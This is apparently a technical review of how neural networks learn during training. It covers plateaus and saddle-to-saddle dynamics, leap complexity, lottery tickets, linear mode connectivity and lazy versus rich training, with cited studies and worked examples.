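In a linear network, every hidden unit grows along the same components at the same rates, so adding units should make little difference. The loss curves hardly changed with more units. In linear attention, adding heads should shorten the plateaus, because with more random starting values, the largest ones tend to be closer together and the next head is less far behind. The plateaus did become shorter with more heads.

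The researchers then varied the strengths of three components, from clearly unequal to equal. In a linear network, equal strengths left only the plateau at the start, and the network learned all three components at once. In linear attention, equal strengths shortened the plateaus but did not remove them, because the heads still had different starting weights.

Another test shows that small weights are not essential for staged learning. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance, which placed it close to an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell quickly at first, and the plateaus came later. The researchers believe nobody had observed this pattern before. When the network started near the manifold with exactly the effective width the task required, the loss fell in a single smooth exponential curve, although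 the network still learned low-rank features. Researchers often take such a curve as a sign of lazy training, in which a network's internal features hardly change, but this result shows that the loss curve alone is not enough to diagnose it.

With ordinary random weights, the plateaus gradually became shorter as the initialisation scale increased. At intermediate scales the plateaus were faint, but the network still learned roughly in order of complexity. Large random weights are almost certain to be far from every low-width manifold, so training from them generally does not go from saddle to saddle.

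Tanh networks are another exception. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so the units' weights line up as they would in a linear network. But tanh(2z) is not 2·tanh(z), so two tanh units with proportional weights do not act as one, and the network need not keep an effective width of one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not show saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general.

Saad and Solla's student also had S-shaped units, yet it went through a long plateau, probably because Saad and Solla fixed every outgoing weight at 1. The units' incoming weights became nearly equal, not just proportional, and units with equal incoming weights act as a single unit whatever nonlinear function they apply.

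Some networks, such as linear networks with a single output, have no later stages because one hidden unit can express every function the full network can.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the course of training only for two-layer networks, although their results about saddles and manifolds also apply to deeper ones. Their simulations of some deep networks also showed plateaus, but it is not clear which layer should gain a unit at each stage. It is also unknown whether their constructions account for every stationary point. If they did, a plateau would be good evidence that the network was computing something a narrower network could compute, but for now a plateau alone doesn't establish this.

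### The first plateau in deep networks

The exact solution for linear networks already shows how depth affects the first plateau. If a component has the same strength in each of D weight matrices, its overall strength follows

da/dt = D·a^(2 − 2/D)·(s − a).

For D = 2 this is the earlier equation, and early growth is exponential. For D = 3 the early growth rate is proportional to a^(4/3), so growth is much slower when a is tiny and much more abrupt once a is large. As the starting size shrinks, the wait then increases as a power of its inverse, rather than logarithmically as with two matrices.

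Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved a similar law for deep networks with smooth nonlinear functions such as tanh. In their setup, the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the remaining layers start at ordinary size. Let Γ be the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the target times the input, which measures how strongly the two are linearly correlated. The time to leave the first saddle is proportional to

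- 1/Γ if r = 1,
- (1/Γ)·ln(1/ε) if r = 2,
- (1/Γ)·ε^(−(r − 2)) if r is 3 or more.

Making the small weights ten times smaller has almost no effect on the wait for r = 1 and adds a fixed amount for r = 2. It multiplies the wait by 10 for r = 3 and by 100 for r = 4. This scaling depends on the number of layers with small weights. The total number of layers, the width and the choice of smooth function change only the constant that multiplies it. In simulations with r from 1 to 6, Rawal and DeWeese fitted this constant at the smallest ε for each r, then used it to predict the escape times for the other values of ε. The predictions closely matched the results over 12 random starts.

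They also found a limit to staged learning. When the target contains several features and the network has a single output, the network learns the features together, in fixed proportions, as it leaves the first saddle. A smooth network is almost linear when its weights are near zero, and a linear function with one output has only one direction to learn, E[yx]. Every feature contributes to that direction, so the features are not yet learned separately. This agrees with the exception for single-output linear networks. The result leaves open whether the features separate later, as they did in Saad and Solla's student.

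The theorem requires Γ > 0, so it does not apply to targets with no linear correlation with the input. It also requires the network's initial output to be positively correlated with the linear part of the target. If the random output weights are as likely to be positive as negative, at most half of initialisations satisfy this.

ReLU networks need separate treatment because a ReLU's kink at zero prevents it from becoming linear there. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) instead uses the fact that doubling all the weights in an L-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by 2^L. When the weights are small enough, their direction (the proportions between them) therefore settles before their overall size has grown much. The weights then grow along this escape direction until they leave the neighbourhood of the saddle.

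Bantzis and colleagues proved that in the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor of at least a constant times ℓ^(1/4). This bound grows slowly, since ℓ^(1/4) only doubles from layer 1 to layer 16, and it does not cover the first few layers. The effect was stronger in a six-layer network trained on MNIST digits. After the first saddle, one singular value dominated every layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second large singular value appeared towards the end of training.

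A small example from the same paper shows how the random start can affect more than labels. Eight points lie evenly spaced around a circle, and the loss pushes the network's output up at every other point and down at the rest. For a network with three layers of weights, the fastest escape direction with rank one in every layer has a speed of about 0.414. Another direction, with a speed of 0.5, uses four neurons in the first layer so that the network responds to two opposite points and outputs zero at the other six. Bantzis and colleagues trained networks from many random starts, and only some runs found an escape direction faster than 0.414. Wider networks found one more often.

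These escape directions correspond to different functions, so reordering the neurons cannot turn one into the other. The experiment followed only the escape from the first saddle, so it does not show whether the difference lasts until the end of training. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that later saddles raise the network's complexity step by step.

#### Faster starts for deep networks

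These delays depend on the structure of the starting weights as well as their size. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to 100 layers on MNIST. With random Gaussian weights, scaled to preserve the average size of signals from layer to layer, deeper networks took longer to train. Training time did not grow with depth when each layer started as a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without stretching it.

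Gaussian and orthogonal initialisation both preserve the size of a typical signal. A product of orthogonal matrices scales all directions equally, but a product of many Gaussian matrices greatly amplifies a few directions and shrinks nearly all the others. With Gaussian initialisation, the gradient reaching the early layers therefore carries almost no information about most directions. Average signal size, which Xavier initialisation controls, is not enough to predict how quickly a deep linear network will learn.

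### When one term makes the next learnable

The components of a linear network are independent, so learning the strong ones does not help with the weak ones. In other tasks, learning one part of the target makes other parts easier to learn, and the order of learning depends on how the parts build on one another. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) introduced a measure of this, called leap complexity, in *SGD learning on neural networks*.

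Suppose the input is a list of d numbers, each randomly +1 or −1, and the target depends on only three of them. Compare two targets:

- x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3
- x1x2x3

The first target has more terms, but a network learns it much faster. For a given ordering of a target's terms, the leap is the largest number of new variables that any one term introduces. The target's leap complexity is the smallest leap that any ordering allows. The first target has a leap complexity of 1 because each term adds one variable to those before it. The second has a leap complexity of 3 because its only term introduces three variables. The target x1 + x1x2x3 has a leap complexity of 2 because its second term adds two variables to the first.

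Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard network with d input variables, trained on a fresh example at each step, needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. Ignoring constants, a network with 100 input variables would need about 100 steps to learn the first target and 10,000 to learn the second.

This follows from the gradients. At the start, a neuron's weight on each variable is around 1/√d, or 0.1 when d is 100. The gradient on w1 from the term x1 does not depend on d. The gradient on w2 from the term x1x2 is proportional to w1, because x1x2 provides no signal about x2 to a neuron that does not yet respond to x1. This gradient is about 0.1 at first and grows tenfold once w1 reaches about 1. Likewise, the gradient on w3 from x1x2x3 is proportional to w1w2, which rises from about 0.01 to about 1 after the network has learned the first two terms.

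If x1x2x3 is the whole target, the gradient for each of the three weights is proportional to the product of the other two, or about 0.01. The weights have to grow together from near zero. If they are equal, their early growth follows the same equation as that of the quadratic units, dw/dt = w², up to a constant. The steps must also be very small, because each uses a single example and the signal is weak compared with the noise.

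Abbe and colleagues illustrate the stages with a longer target, whose terms are x1 and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 variables. The leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. They trained a network with 300 neurons and 100 input variables, and the loss fell in stages as the network learned the terms one after another. The stages took roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, as the conjecture predicts.

Methods that learn only how to weight a fixed set of features need on the order of d³ examples for both x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 and x1x2x3, because the target's degree determines the difficulty for them. The intermediate terms make the longer target easier to learn only if the network's features change during training.

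The order of learning here depends mainly on the target and less on the random initialisation. In the case Abbe and colleagues proved, a neuron is guaranteed to learn a product such as x1x2x3 only if its initial weights on those variables have the right combination of signs, which happens for about half of all neurons. A narrow network might, by chance, have no such neurons. A wide network has many of them for nearly every random seed, so the seed mostly determines which neurons learn the term.

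Abbe and colleagues proved their conjecture only for Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks that train one layer at a time, with an added rule to stop the weights from growing too large. The targets must consist of terms that each contain the previous one, and the proof gives the predicted length of every stage only if the leaps get larger and the step size changes between stages. They did not analyse the reuse of examples, which is part of ordinary training, but they conjecture that it lowers the number of examples needed to about d^(leap/2). Learning x1x2x3 with 100 variables would then take about 1,000 examples instead of 10,000.

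## From 2018: lottery tickets and how early a run's outcome is settled

A wide network is more likely than a narrow one to contain neurons that happen to start with the right signs. Frankle and Carbin (2018) made a similar argument about individual connections in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They proposed that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller network whose starting weights happen to suit the task, and that this smaller network could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone.

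The idea came from pruning, which means removing weights from a trained network. Pruning can often remove more than 90% of the weights without harming accuracy. But when researchers trained the remaining small network from new random weights, it usually did worse than the original.

### Finding a ticket

Frankle and Carbin's procedure has five steps:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
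2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights closest to zero, for example the smallest 20% in each layer. The mask is the record of which weights survive.
4. Reset the surviving weights to the values saved in step 1.
5. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 3 until it is small enough.

Pruning 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves 0.8^7, or about 21%, of them after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen. If the final network, trained on its own, matches the full network's test accuracy without needing more training steps, it is a "winning ticket". As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but gave the surviving connections new random weights.

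They first trained LeNet, a network with two hidden layers and 266,000 weights, on MNIST digits. With 21% of its weights left, the ticket reached its lowest loss on held-back examples 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy stayed at or above the full network's until only about 3.6% of the weights remained. With the same 21% mask but new random weights, the network took 2.5 times as long as the ticket to reach its lowest loss, and was half a percentage point less accurate at that point.

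The gains were larger in three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Their best tickets kept 5% to 26% of the weights and were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks. In two of the three, though, moderately pruned networks also maintained or improved accuracy when retrained from new random weights, so some of the benefit may have come from the mask alone.

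Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket's weights moved further during training than the network's other weights, so the ticket's weights had not simply started close to their final values.

The experiment shows that a very sparse network can learn well from the start, given the right combination of mask and starting weights. It doesn't provide a way to recognise good starting weights in advance, because finding the mask requires at least one full training run on the same data. Nor does it show that the full network learned by training the ticket inside it. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that gradient descent does seek out and train a well-initialised part of the network, but they said that they had not tested this. (Researchers have since trained other parts of networks alone, including attention heads.)

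The mask itself also carries a lot of information about the task. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied masks to networks with random weights and tested them without training them. With a mask that kept the weights that had ended up large without changing sign during training, the networks reached up to 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing on either dataset. Their explanation is that removing a weight sets it to zero, and many of the removed weights were moving towards zero anyway, so applying the mask does part of what training would do.

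### The signs of the starting weights

Zhou and colleagues also investigated which property of the starting weights a ticket needs. They replaced a ticket's starting weights in three ways:

- with new random values
- with the ticket's own values, shuffled within each layer
- with values of one fixed size per layer, either positive or negative

None of these networks trained as well as the original ticket, but all three replacements worked better if every weight kept its original sign. With the original signs, even weights of one fixed size did about as well as the original values, so the individual sizes of the ticket's starting weights hardly mattered.

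Signs also mattered in the two-neuron example from the start of this report, where a neuron whose incoming weight started at 0.5 could never learn to fit the point x = −1, but one that started at −0.5 could. Zhou and colleagues suggest that, more generally, training has difficulty moving a ticket's weights across zero. They tested only a small fully connected network and small convolutional networks, and noted that the original ticket procedure was already known to fail for larger networks on ImageNet.

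### Why larger networks needed a later reset

When Frankle and Carbin trained two deeper networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, at the usual step size, their tickets did no better than the same masks with fresh weights. The procedure worked better with a smaller step size or with warmup, which gradually raises the step size from zero at the start of training.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a simpler remedy, which was to reset the surviving weights to their values from shortly after the start of training instead of their initial values. For VGG-19, resetting to step 100 of about 112,000 was enough for the pruned network to exceed the full network's accuracy. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, resetting to a point 4.4% of the way through training let them remove 70% of the weights without losing accuracy.

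A hundred steps is a tiny part of the run, so something important must happen early. The researchers soon replaced this paper with another, in which they ran tests to find out what that was.

### The branching experiment

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained the two copies to the end with different data orders and different random changes to the images, such as flips. If the first k steps had settled the run's outcome, the two copies should end up close to each other in a useful sense.

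Distance between weights is hard to interpret, so Frankle and colleagues measured error along the straight line between the two networks' final weights, W and W′. Each point on the line is a set of weights αW + (1 − α)W′, with α between 0 and 1. The barrier is the highest error along the line minus the average error of the two ends. The networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero, and they counted anything below two percentage points as close enough.

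Requiring the path to be straight makes this a demanding test. Earlier research had found curved paths of nearly constant loss between networks trained from different starting weights, so finding some low-loss path is only weak evidence that two runs are alike.

When the copies separated at step zero, only LeNet's stayed connected. For the other networks, error at weights between the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from the same weights. Copies made later stayed connected, and the table gives the earliest checkpoint at which this happened on test images, for full and heavily pruned networks. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

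| Network | Data | Full network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | start | start |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3%) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

Frankle and colleagues tested whether the result arose because copies made later have less time to drift apart. They gave the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies a full-length training run after they separated, whatever the value of k. The barriers were the same as before, so the result depended on the state of the network at step k.

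For the two ImageNet networks, the result depends on whether error is measured on training or test images. ResNet-50's copies became connected later on training images, and Inception-v3's did not become connected on training images at any checkpoint the researchers tried.

The experiment also helps explain the lottery tickets. At these levels of pruning, a pruned network matched the full network's accuracy only if its own copies stayed connected. Where resetting the weights to their starting values failed, resetting them to a later checkpoint restored accuracy, from about the checkpoint at which the copies began to stay connected. Smaller step sizes and warmup, which had made tickets possible in the deeper CIFAR-10 networks, also made the copies connected from the start. A plausible reason is that a mask reflects which weights mattered at the end of one particular run, so it may not fit if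 retraining from the start leads to a different solution. The close correlation between connectedness and accuracy does not prove that instability causes the loss of accuracy.

"Settled" here means only that a different data order no longer takes the network out of one connected region of low error. Two networks in the same region can still give different answers on individual inputs. Researchers have also used barriers as a sign that networks have learned different rules, but a barrier can have a much simpler cause.

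### Connecting separate runs by reordering units

A network with two ReLU neurons and no biases can perfectly fit the training points x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1. One solution has incoming weights of 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second, with both outgoing weights at 1. Swapping the neurons gives another solution that computes the same function. Halfway between the two solutions, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero everywhere and the loss is 1 (half the squared error, summed over the two points). This barrier comes entirely from the order of the neurons.

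Nothing makes two runs from different random starts put their units in the same order. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this explains the barriers between them. If they are right, suitably reordering one network's units should leave almost no barrier along the straight line between any two independently trained networks.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three methods for finding such a reordering. They used them to connect two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no barrier, which they believe had not been demonstrated before. They argue that the loss surfaces of neural networks often contain nearly a single basin once one allows for reordering, which would mean that much of the difference between two runs' weights is only in how their units are ordered.

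One common way to align two networks is to run both on the same images, record every unit's outputs, and pair the units of one network with those of the other, layer by layer, so that the total correlation between partners is as high as possible. Another way is to pair units with similar weights. An efficient algorithm can find the best pairing for a single layer, but finding the best reordering of the whole network takes too much computation, so practical methods approximate it.

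Even well-matched units are not identical, so averaging them reduces the variance of their signals. If two units' signals each have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.5, their average has a variance of 0.75. The signals in the averaged network can therefore shrink from layer to layer, which researchers call variance collapse. Rescaling the averaged network's units to restore the variance often lowers the barrier considerably.

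For linear networks, one can prove that the order of hidden units matters. Suppose a network computes W2·W1·x, where both matrices are square and invertible. Every perfect solution has the same product W2·W1, so one can reach any solution from any other by replacing W1 with gW1 and W2 with W2g⁻¹, for some invertible matrix g. If g has a negative determinant, no continuous path of perfect solutions joins the two, because the determinant of W1 would have to pass through zero, where W1 is not invertible. Swapping two hidden units in one of the solutions reverses the sign of the determinant, so a path then exists. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that all perfect solutions of such networks, including those with more layers, are connected once their hidden units are suitably reordered. The paths can be curved, so this is a weaker property than linear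 mode connectivity.

#### Where alignment fails

Alignment does not always work, and Ainsworth and colleagues themselves give a counterexample to the single-basin idea. In practice, how well it works depends heavily on the network's width. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that the barrier left after alignment shrank as a ResNet-20 got wider. A larger barrier remained for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A remaining barrier can mean that the networks really differ or only that the search missed a better reordering, and the barrier alone is not enough to tell which.

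Even if networks B and C can each be reordered to connect to network A, the reordered B and C may not connect to each other. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the existing evidence supported only the claim about pairs. A single basin in the stronger sense would require one reordering of each network that connects it to all the others at once. The paper gives initial evidence that this may be possible in wide networks, since barriers among three networks decreased as width increased.

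Transformers have further symmetries. An attention head's scores depend only on the product of its query and key weights, so both can change in compensating ways without changing the scores. Aligning two transformers may therefore take more than matching up their heads. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) studies equivalent attention weights and their bearing on linear mode connectivity, and *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) approaches connectivity through the identifiability of neurons.

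### Moving a ticket to a new start

The order of units also complicates Frankle and Carbin's control experiment. A mask might keep the connection from unit 3 in one layer to unit 7 in the next because of what those units did in the original run. In a run from fresh weights, units 3 and 7 may do something else. The control could therefore fail because the mask keeps the wrong connections for the new run, rather than because the fresh weights are worse.

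To test this, Adnan and colleagues trained two full networks, A and B, from different starting weights, and found a mask by pruning A. They then aligned the trained networks and reordered A's mask to match B's units. They trained B with the reordered mask and compared the result with B trained with the mask in its original order, and with A trained with that same original mask, which is the usual ticket.

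Reordering the mask made little difference when training began from B's random starting weights. In a ResNet-20 four times the usual width, with 97% of the weights removed, reordering raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 92.6% to 92.8%. The usual ticket reached 93.0% from its own starting weights, so the gap was only 0.4 percentage points to begin with.

Starting from a checkpoint at epoch 25 of 200 made the differences clearer. The same network reached 92.7% with the original mask, 94.1% with the reordered mask and 94.9% with the usual ticket, so reordering closed about two thirds of the gap. It closed 13% of the gap in the standard-width ResNet-20 and 69% in a version sixteen times as wide. This is consistent with better alignment producing a better mask, although the share did not rise steadily at the widths in between. On ImageNet, with 90% of ResNet-50's weights removed, reordering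 raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.4%, while the usual ticket reached 70.7%.

With the alignment methods available, mismatched units therefore explain only part of why a mask does not suit another run, though they explain a large part in wide networks. The weak effect at the random start also fits the branching experiment, because Adnan and colleagues computed the alignment using the network at the end of B's first run, and a second run from the same random weights may arrange its units differently. The method doesn't reduce the computation needed to train a sparse network, since it requires training two full networks first.

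They also measured how much a ticket determines the function a network learns. They trained five networks with the same mask and starting point but different data orders, and compared them with five networks that had each gone through the whole pruning procedure independently. All ten were standard-width ResNet-20s with 90% of their weights removed, and both groups averaged about 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Networks from the shared ticket disagreed with one another on 3.5% of predictions, compared with 9.3% for the independent networks, so sharing the mask and starting point removed more than half of the disagreement.

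### How small a change can redirect a run

In the branching experiment, the copies saw different data at every step after they separated, so the experiment could not show whether one small disturbance would have been enough to send them to different places or whether this took many. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested whether one was enough. They trained a network to step t, copied it and slightly changed one copy's weights. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with the same random changes to the images, so the original disturbance was the only source of any later difference.

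A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 was extremely sensitive to small changes at the start of training. A disturbance only 0.01% as large as the starting weights led to a large barrier between the trained copies, and so did changing a single weight. This agrees with Jordan's finding that changing one bit could produce the full amount of disagreement between runs.

The sensitivity soon declined. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same disturbances 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000, the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through, only disturbances about 10% as large as the starting weights still produced a barrier. Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 took until step 2,000 to settle, but their test was harder because the copies were trained on different data for the rest of the run instead of being disturbed once.

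At the start of training, the direction of the disturbance made little difference. Random noise separated the copies, and so did a change along the direction of an ordinary training step. Later in training, the networks withstood random noise better. This suggests that the early sensitivity comes from the state of the network rather than from a special direction of disturbance.

Kwok and colleagues then tried to align the separated copies by reordering their units, but the barriers did not shrink. This is surprising because the same kind of method can lower the barriers between networks with entirely different starting weights. They conclude that the disturbances probably led to real differences in function, not just a reshuffling of units. In support of this, the copies' internal representations also differed more when the barriers were higher. Kwok and colleagues could not rule out that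 a more computationally intensive search would find a reordering that worked.

When Kwok and colleagues tracked the distance between the copies' weights and the barrier between the copies, neither grew exponentially over training. The difference between two units on Saad and Solla's plateau does grow exponentially, so the mathematics of two units separating within one network does not carry over directly to two runs separating from each other. Kwok and colleagues leave open the mechanism behind the sensitivity.

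Longer warmup, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made the start of training less sensitive to disturbance, with the change of network helping most. Combining the wider network with longer warmup worked better than either alone, but did not remove the barriers between copies disturbed at the start. Weight decay and Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, made training more sensitive.

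Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an already trained network on a new task, was generally much more stable than training from random weights. For image networks, it also became more stable the longer the original training had lasted. Language models did not always follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of its original training. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. They also found that fine-tuning OLMo, a newer model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems was less stable after longer original training.

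## From 2018: large and small starting weights

Kwok and colleagues showed that a tiny change to the starting weights can send a training run in a different direction, but nobody can predict which. Multiplying all the starting weights by the same number has a more predictable effect. With large starting weights, a network can fit its training data while hardly changing its internal features, which researchers call lazy training. With small starting weights, it has to learn new features before it can fit the data, which is called rich training. Lazy and rich training can produce different functions even when both fit the data perfectly.

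### Fitting the data without changing the features

For small changes to its weights, a network's output changes almost in proportion:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w0, x) + (w − w0)·∇f(w0, x)

Here w0 is the list of starting weights and ∇f(w0, x) is the list of the output's derivatives with respect to each weight. If the approximation holds until the end of training, the network acts as a linear model with these derivatives as its features. The random starting weights determine the features, and training only changes how much of each is used.

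The neural tangent kernel summarises these features. For two inputs x and x′, it is the dot product K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x)·∇f(w, x′). If the network's error on x′ is e, a small gradient step of size η on that example changes the output at x by about −η·e·K(x, x′). The kernel measures how much learning about one input affects the output at another. It hardly changes in lazy training, so the starting weights determine how the network generalises, whereas in rich training it changes to suit the task.

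Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018. They proved that as a network's layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed formula and stays constant during training. The formula does not depend on the random seed, so in this limit the random starting weights affect what the network learns only through its initial outputs.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) argued in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that laziness, which had looked like a property of very wide networks, is caused by scale. If a model's output starts at zero and we multiply it by a large number α, the original output has to change by only 1/α to change the final output by 1. The weights therefore move about 1/α as far, and the features barely change. Almost any model can be made lazy in this way, whatever its width. In a ReLU network without biases,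 making all the starting weights larger has the same effect as multiplying the output. Chizat and colleagues also found that convolutional image networks performed worse when trained lazily, and concluded that laziness was unlikely to explain the successes of deep learning.

*An Introduction to the Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Kunin, 2025) illustrates the difference with a wide ReLU student network and a narrow ReLU teacher. When the starting weights were large, the student fitted the data quickly and its neurons moved very little. When the starting weights were small, the student's neurons lined up with the teacher's, and the loss went through long plateaus during training.

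### Two perfect fits to one example

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found a model simple enough to solve for every starting scale. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + …, but builds each coefficient from two trained weights:

w_i = u_i² − v_i²

All the u's and v's start at α, so every coefficient starts at zero and the model initially computes the same function for any α.

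Suppose there is one training example x with target y, and let r = y − f(x) be the amount by which the output falls short. With half the squared error as the loss, gradient flow gives

du_i/dt = 2r·x_i·u_i and dv_i/dt = −2r·x_i·v_i.

At every moment u_i grows by the same proportion as v_i shrinks, so their product stays at α². The solution is u_i = α·exp(c·x_i/2) and v_i = α·exp(−c·x_i/2), where c is four times the integral of r over time. Squaring and subtracting gives

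w_i = 2α²·sinh(c·x_i).

The function sinh(z) = (e^z − e^−z)/2 is close to z when z is small and grows exponentially when z is large. Training stops when the output matches the target, and that condition determines c.

For the input x = (2, 1) with target 2, any coefficients with 2w_1 + w_2 = 2 fit. If α = 1, c is about 0.2, where sinh is nearly linear, so training ends with coefficients nearly proportional to the inputs, (0.80, 0.39). If α = 0.01, c has to reach about 4.6 to make up for the tiny factor α². There sinh grows exponentially, so the coefficient on the larger input becomes much larger than the other, and training ends at (0.995, 0.010).

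Both models give exactly 2 on the training example. On the new input (0, 1), the model with the small start predicts 0.01 and the other predicts 0.39. The training loss cannot tell us which is right, because that depends on the true rule. If the rule is sparse and uses only the first input, with coefficients (1, 0), the correct answer is 0 and the small start is almost exactly right. If the rule spreads its weight over both inputs, as (0.8, 0.4) does, the correct answer is 0.4 and the large start is almost exactly right. (Sparsity alone is not enough with so little data. The rule (0, 2) is also sparse and fits the example, and the small start does worse on it than the large one.)

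#### What the start makes gradient flow prefer

Woodworth and colleagues proved that whenever gradient flow fits all the training examples perfectly, it picks the perfect fit with the lowest value of

Q(w) = α²·Σ q(w_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so with a large α, gradient flow converges to the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, which are (0.8, 0.4) in the example. For large z, q(z) grows like |z|·ln|z|, and as α shrinks, the solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, here (1, 0).

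The difference becomes large when there are many inputs and few examples. Learning a rule that uses r out of d inputs takes on the order of r·ln(d) examples with small starting weights, and on the order of d with large ones. For a rule that uses 5 of 1,000 inputs, that is about 35 examples compared with 1,000, ignoring constants.

A small start is not always this effective. In a similar example with x = (1.1, 1) and target 1.1, the two inputs are almost equally strong. The sparsest fit with the smallest coefficients is still (1, 0), but training with α = 0.01 ends at (0.71, 0.32). Bringing the second coefficient down to 0.01 would take an α of about 10^-11. This is because, as with the stages in linear networks, exponential growth separates two components only slowly if their strengths are similar. Woodworth and colleagues show that for some problems α has to be exponentially small before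 the solution is close to the sparse limit.

More layers make the separation faster. If each coefficient is u³ − v³ instead, and α³ is set to 10^-4, as α² was before, training ends at about (0.96, 0.04). Each weight now grows in proportion to its own square, so a small lead widens rapidly, as it did among attention heads. Woodworth and colleagues proved that for three or more factors the required α shrinks only polynomially.

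The same example shows that gradient descent can end at a set of weights that fits the data but isn't the nearest one to the starting weights. For x = (1.1, 1) and α = 0.01, the nearest perfect fit has coefficients of about (0.99, 0.01), but gradient flow ends at (0.71, 0.32) because its route depends on the slope at every point along the way, not only on the distance.

### Where width comes in

Infinite width can make a network lazy, as large starting weights do, because the small contributions of many units add up. Suppose k hidden units each contribute u_j·v_j·x to the output, and all the weights start at random values of typical size α. For an input of 1, the tangent kernel is the sum of all the squared weights, or about 2kα². To change the output by 1, the weights need to move by only about 1/(2kα²) of their own size.

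With one unit and α = 0.01, the weights must grow about a hundredfold to produce an output of 1, so training is rich. With a million units and the same α, kα² is 100 and the weights need to change by only 0.5%, so training is lazy. The wide network's output starts at only about 0.1, so a small initial output does not guarantee rich training.

Woodworth and colleagues tested this on ten-by-ten tables in which each entry was the product of one number for its row and one for its column. They trained a two-layer linear model on 60 of the 100 entries to see whether it would fill in the other 40. The behaviour changed at around kα² = 1. Well below that, the model recovered the missing entries, but well above it, the model fitted the 60 known entries and left its predictions for the other 40 at their random starting values, which were determined by the seed alone.

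Networks with standard starting weights seem to begin just outside the lazy regime. Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST digits, multiplying a standard set of starting weights by α. Every run reached 100% training accuracy. Test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2, which includes the standard scale (α = 1). It was about 2.4% for α of 50 or more, close to the 2.7% they got by leaving the hidden layer at its random values and training only the output layer. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern.

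The researchers suggest this is a good starting point, because smaller weights favour useful features but start closer to the saddle point at zero, where training is slow. This is their interpretation of a few experiments. They see further support in the effort that went into designing the standard scales, although those designs mainly aimed to keep signals from growing or shrinking from layer to layer.

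### What a symmetry preserves

Under gradient flow, a continuous symmetry can keep a quantity computed from the weights fixed at its starting value throughout training. In Woodworth and colleagues' model, this quantity is the product u·v. In the two-layer linear networks of earlier sections, it is the difference between the squares of the two layers' weights.

Take a ReLU neuron with one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v. Multiplying u by 1 + ε and v by 1 − ε, for a tiny ε, leaves the function unchanged to first order. The loss is therefore flat in that direction:

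u·∂L/∂u − v·∂L/∂v = 0.

Gradient flow sets du/dt = −∂L/∂u and dv/dt = −∂L/∂v. Substituting these gives u·du/dt − v·dv/dt = 0, so u² − v² does not change.

All the settings with the same product u·v lie on a curve and compute the same function. The gradient is at right angles to these curves, so training cannot move along one towards a more balanced setting of the same function. The starting weights determine which path training takes across the curves.

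Other symmetries preserve other quantities:

- If adding the same constant to a group of weights changes nothing, as with the final biases of a classifier that converts its scores into shares, the sum of those weights is fixed.
- If multiplying a group of weights by any positive number changes nothing, as with weights whose output the network immediately rescales to a standard size, the sum of their squares is fixed.
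- In Woodworth and colleagues' model, mixing a little of v into u and the same proportion of u into v leaves u² − v² unchanged to first order, and the product u·v is fixed.

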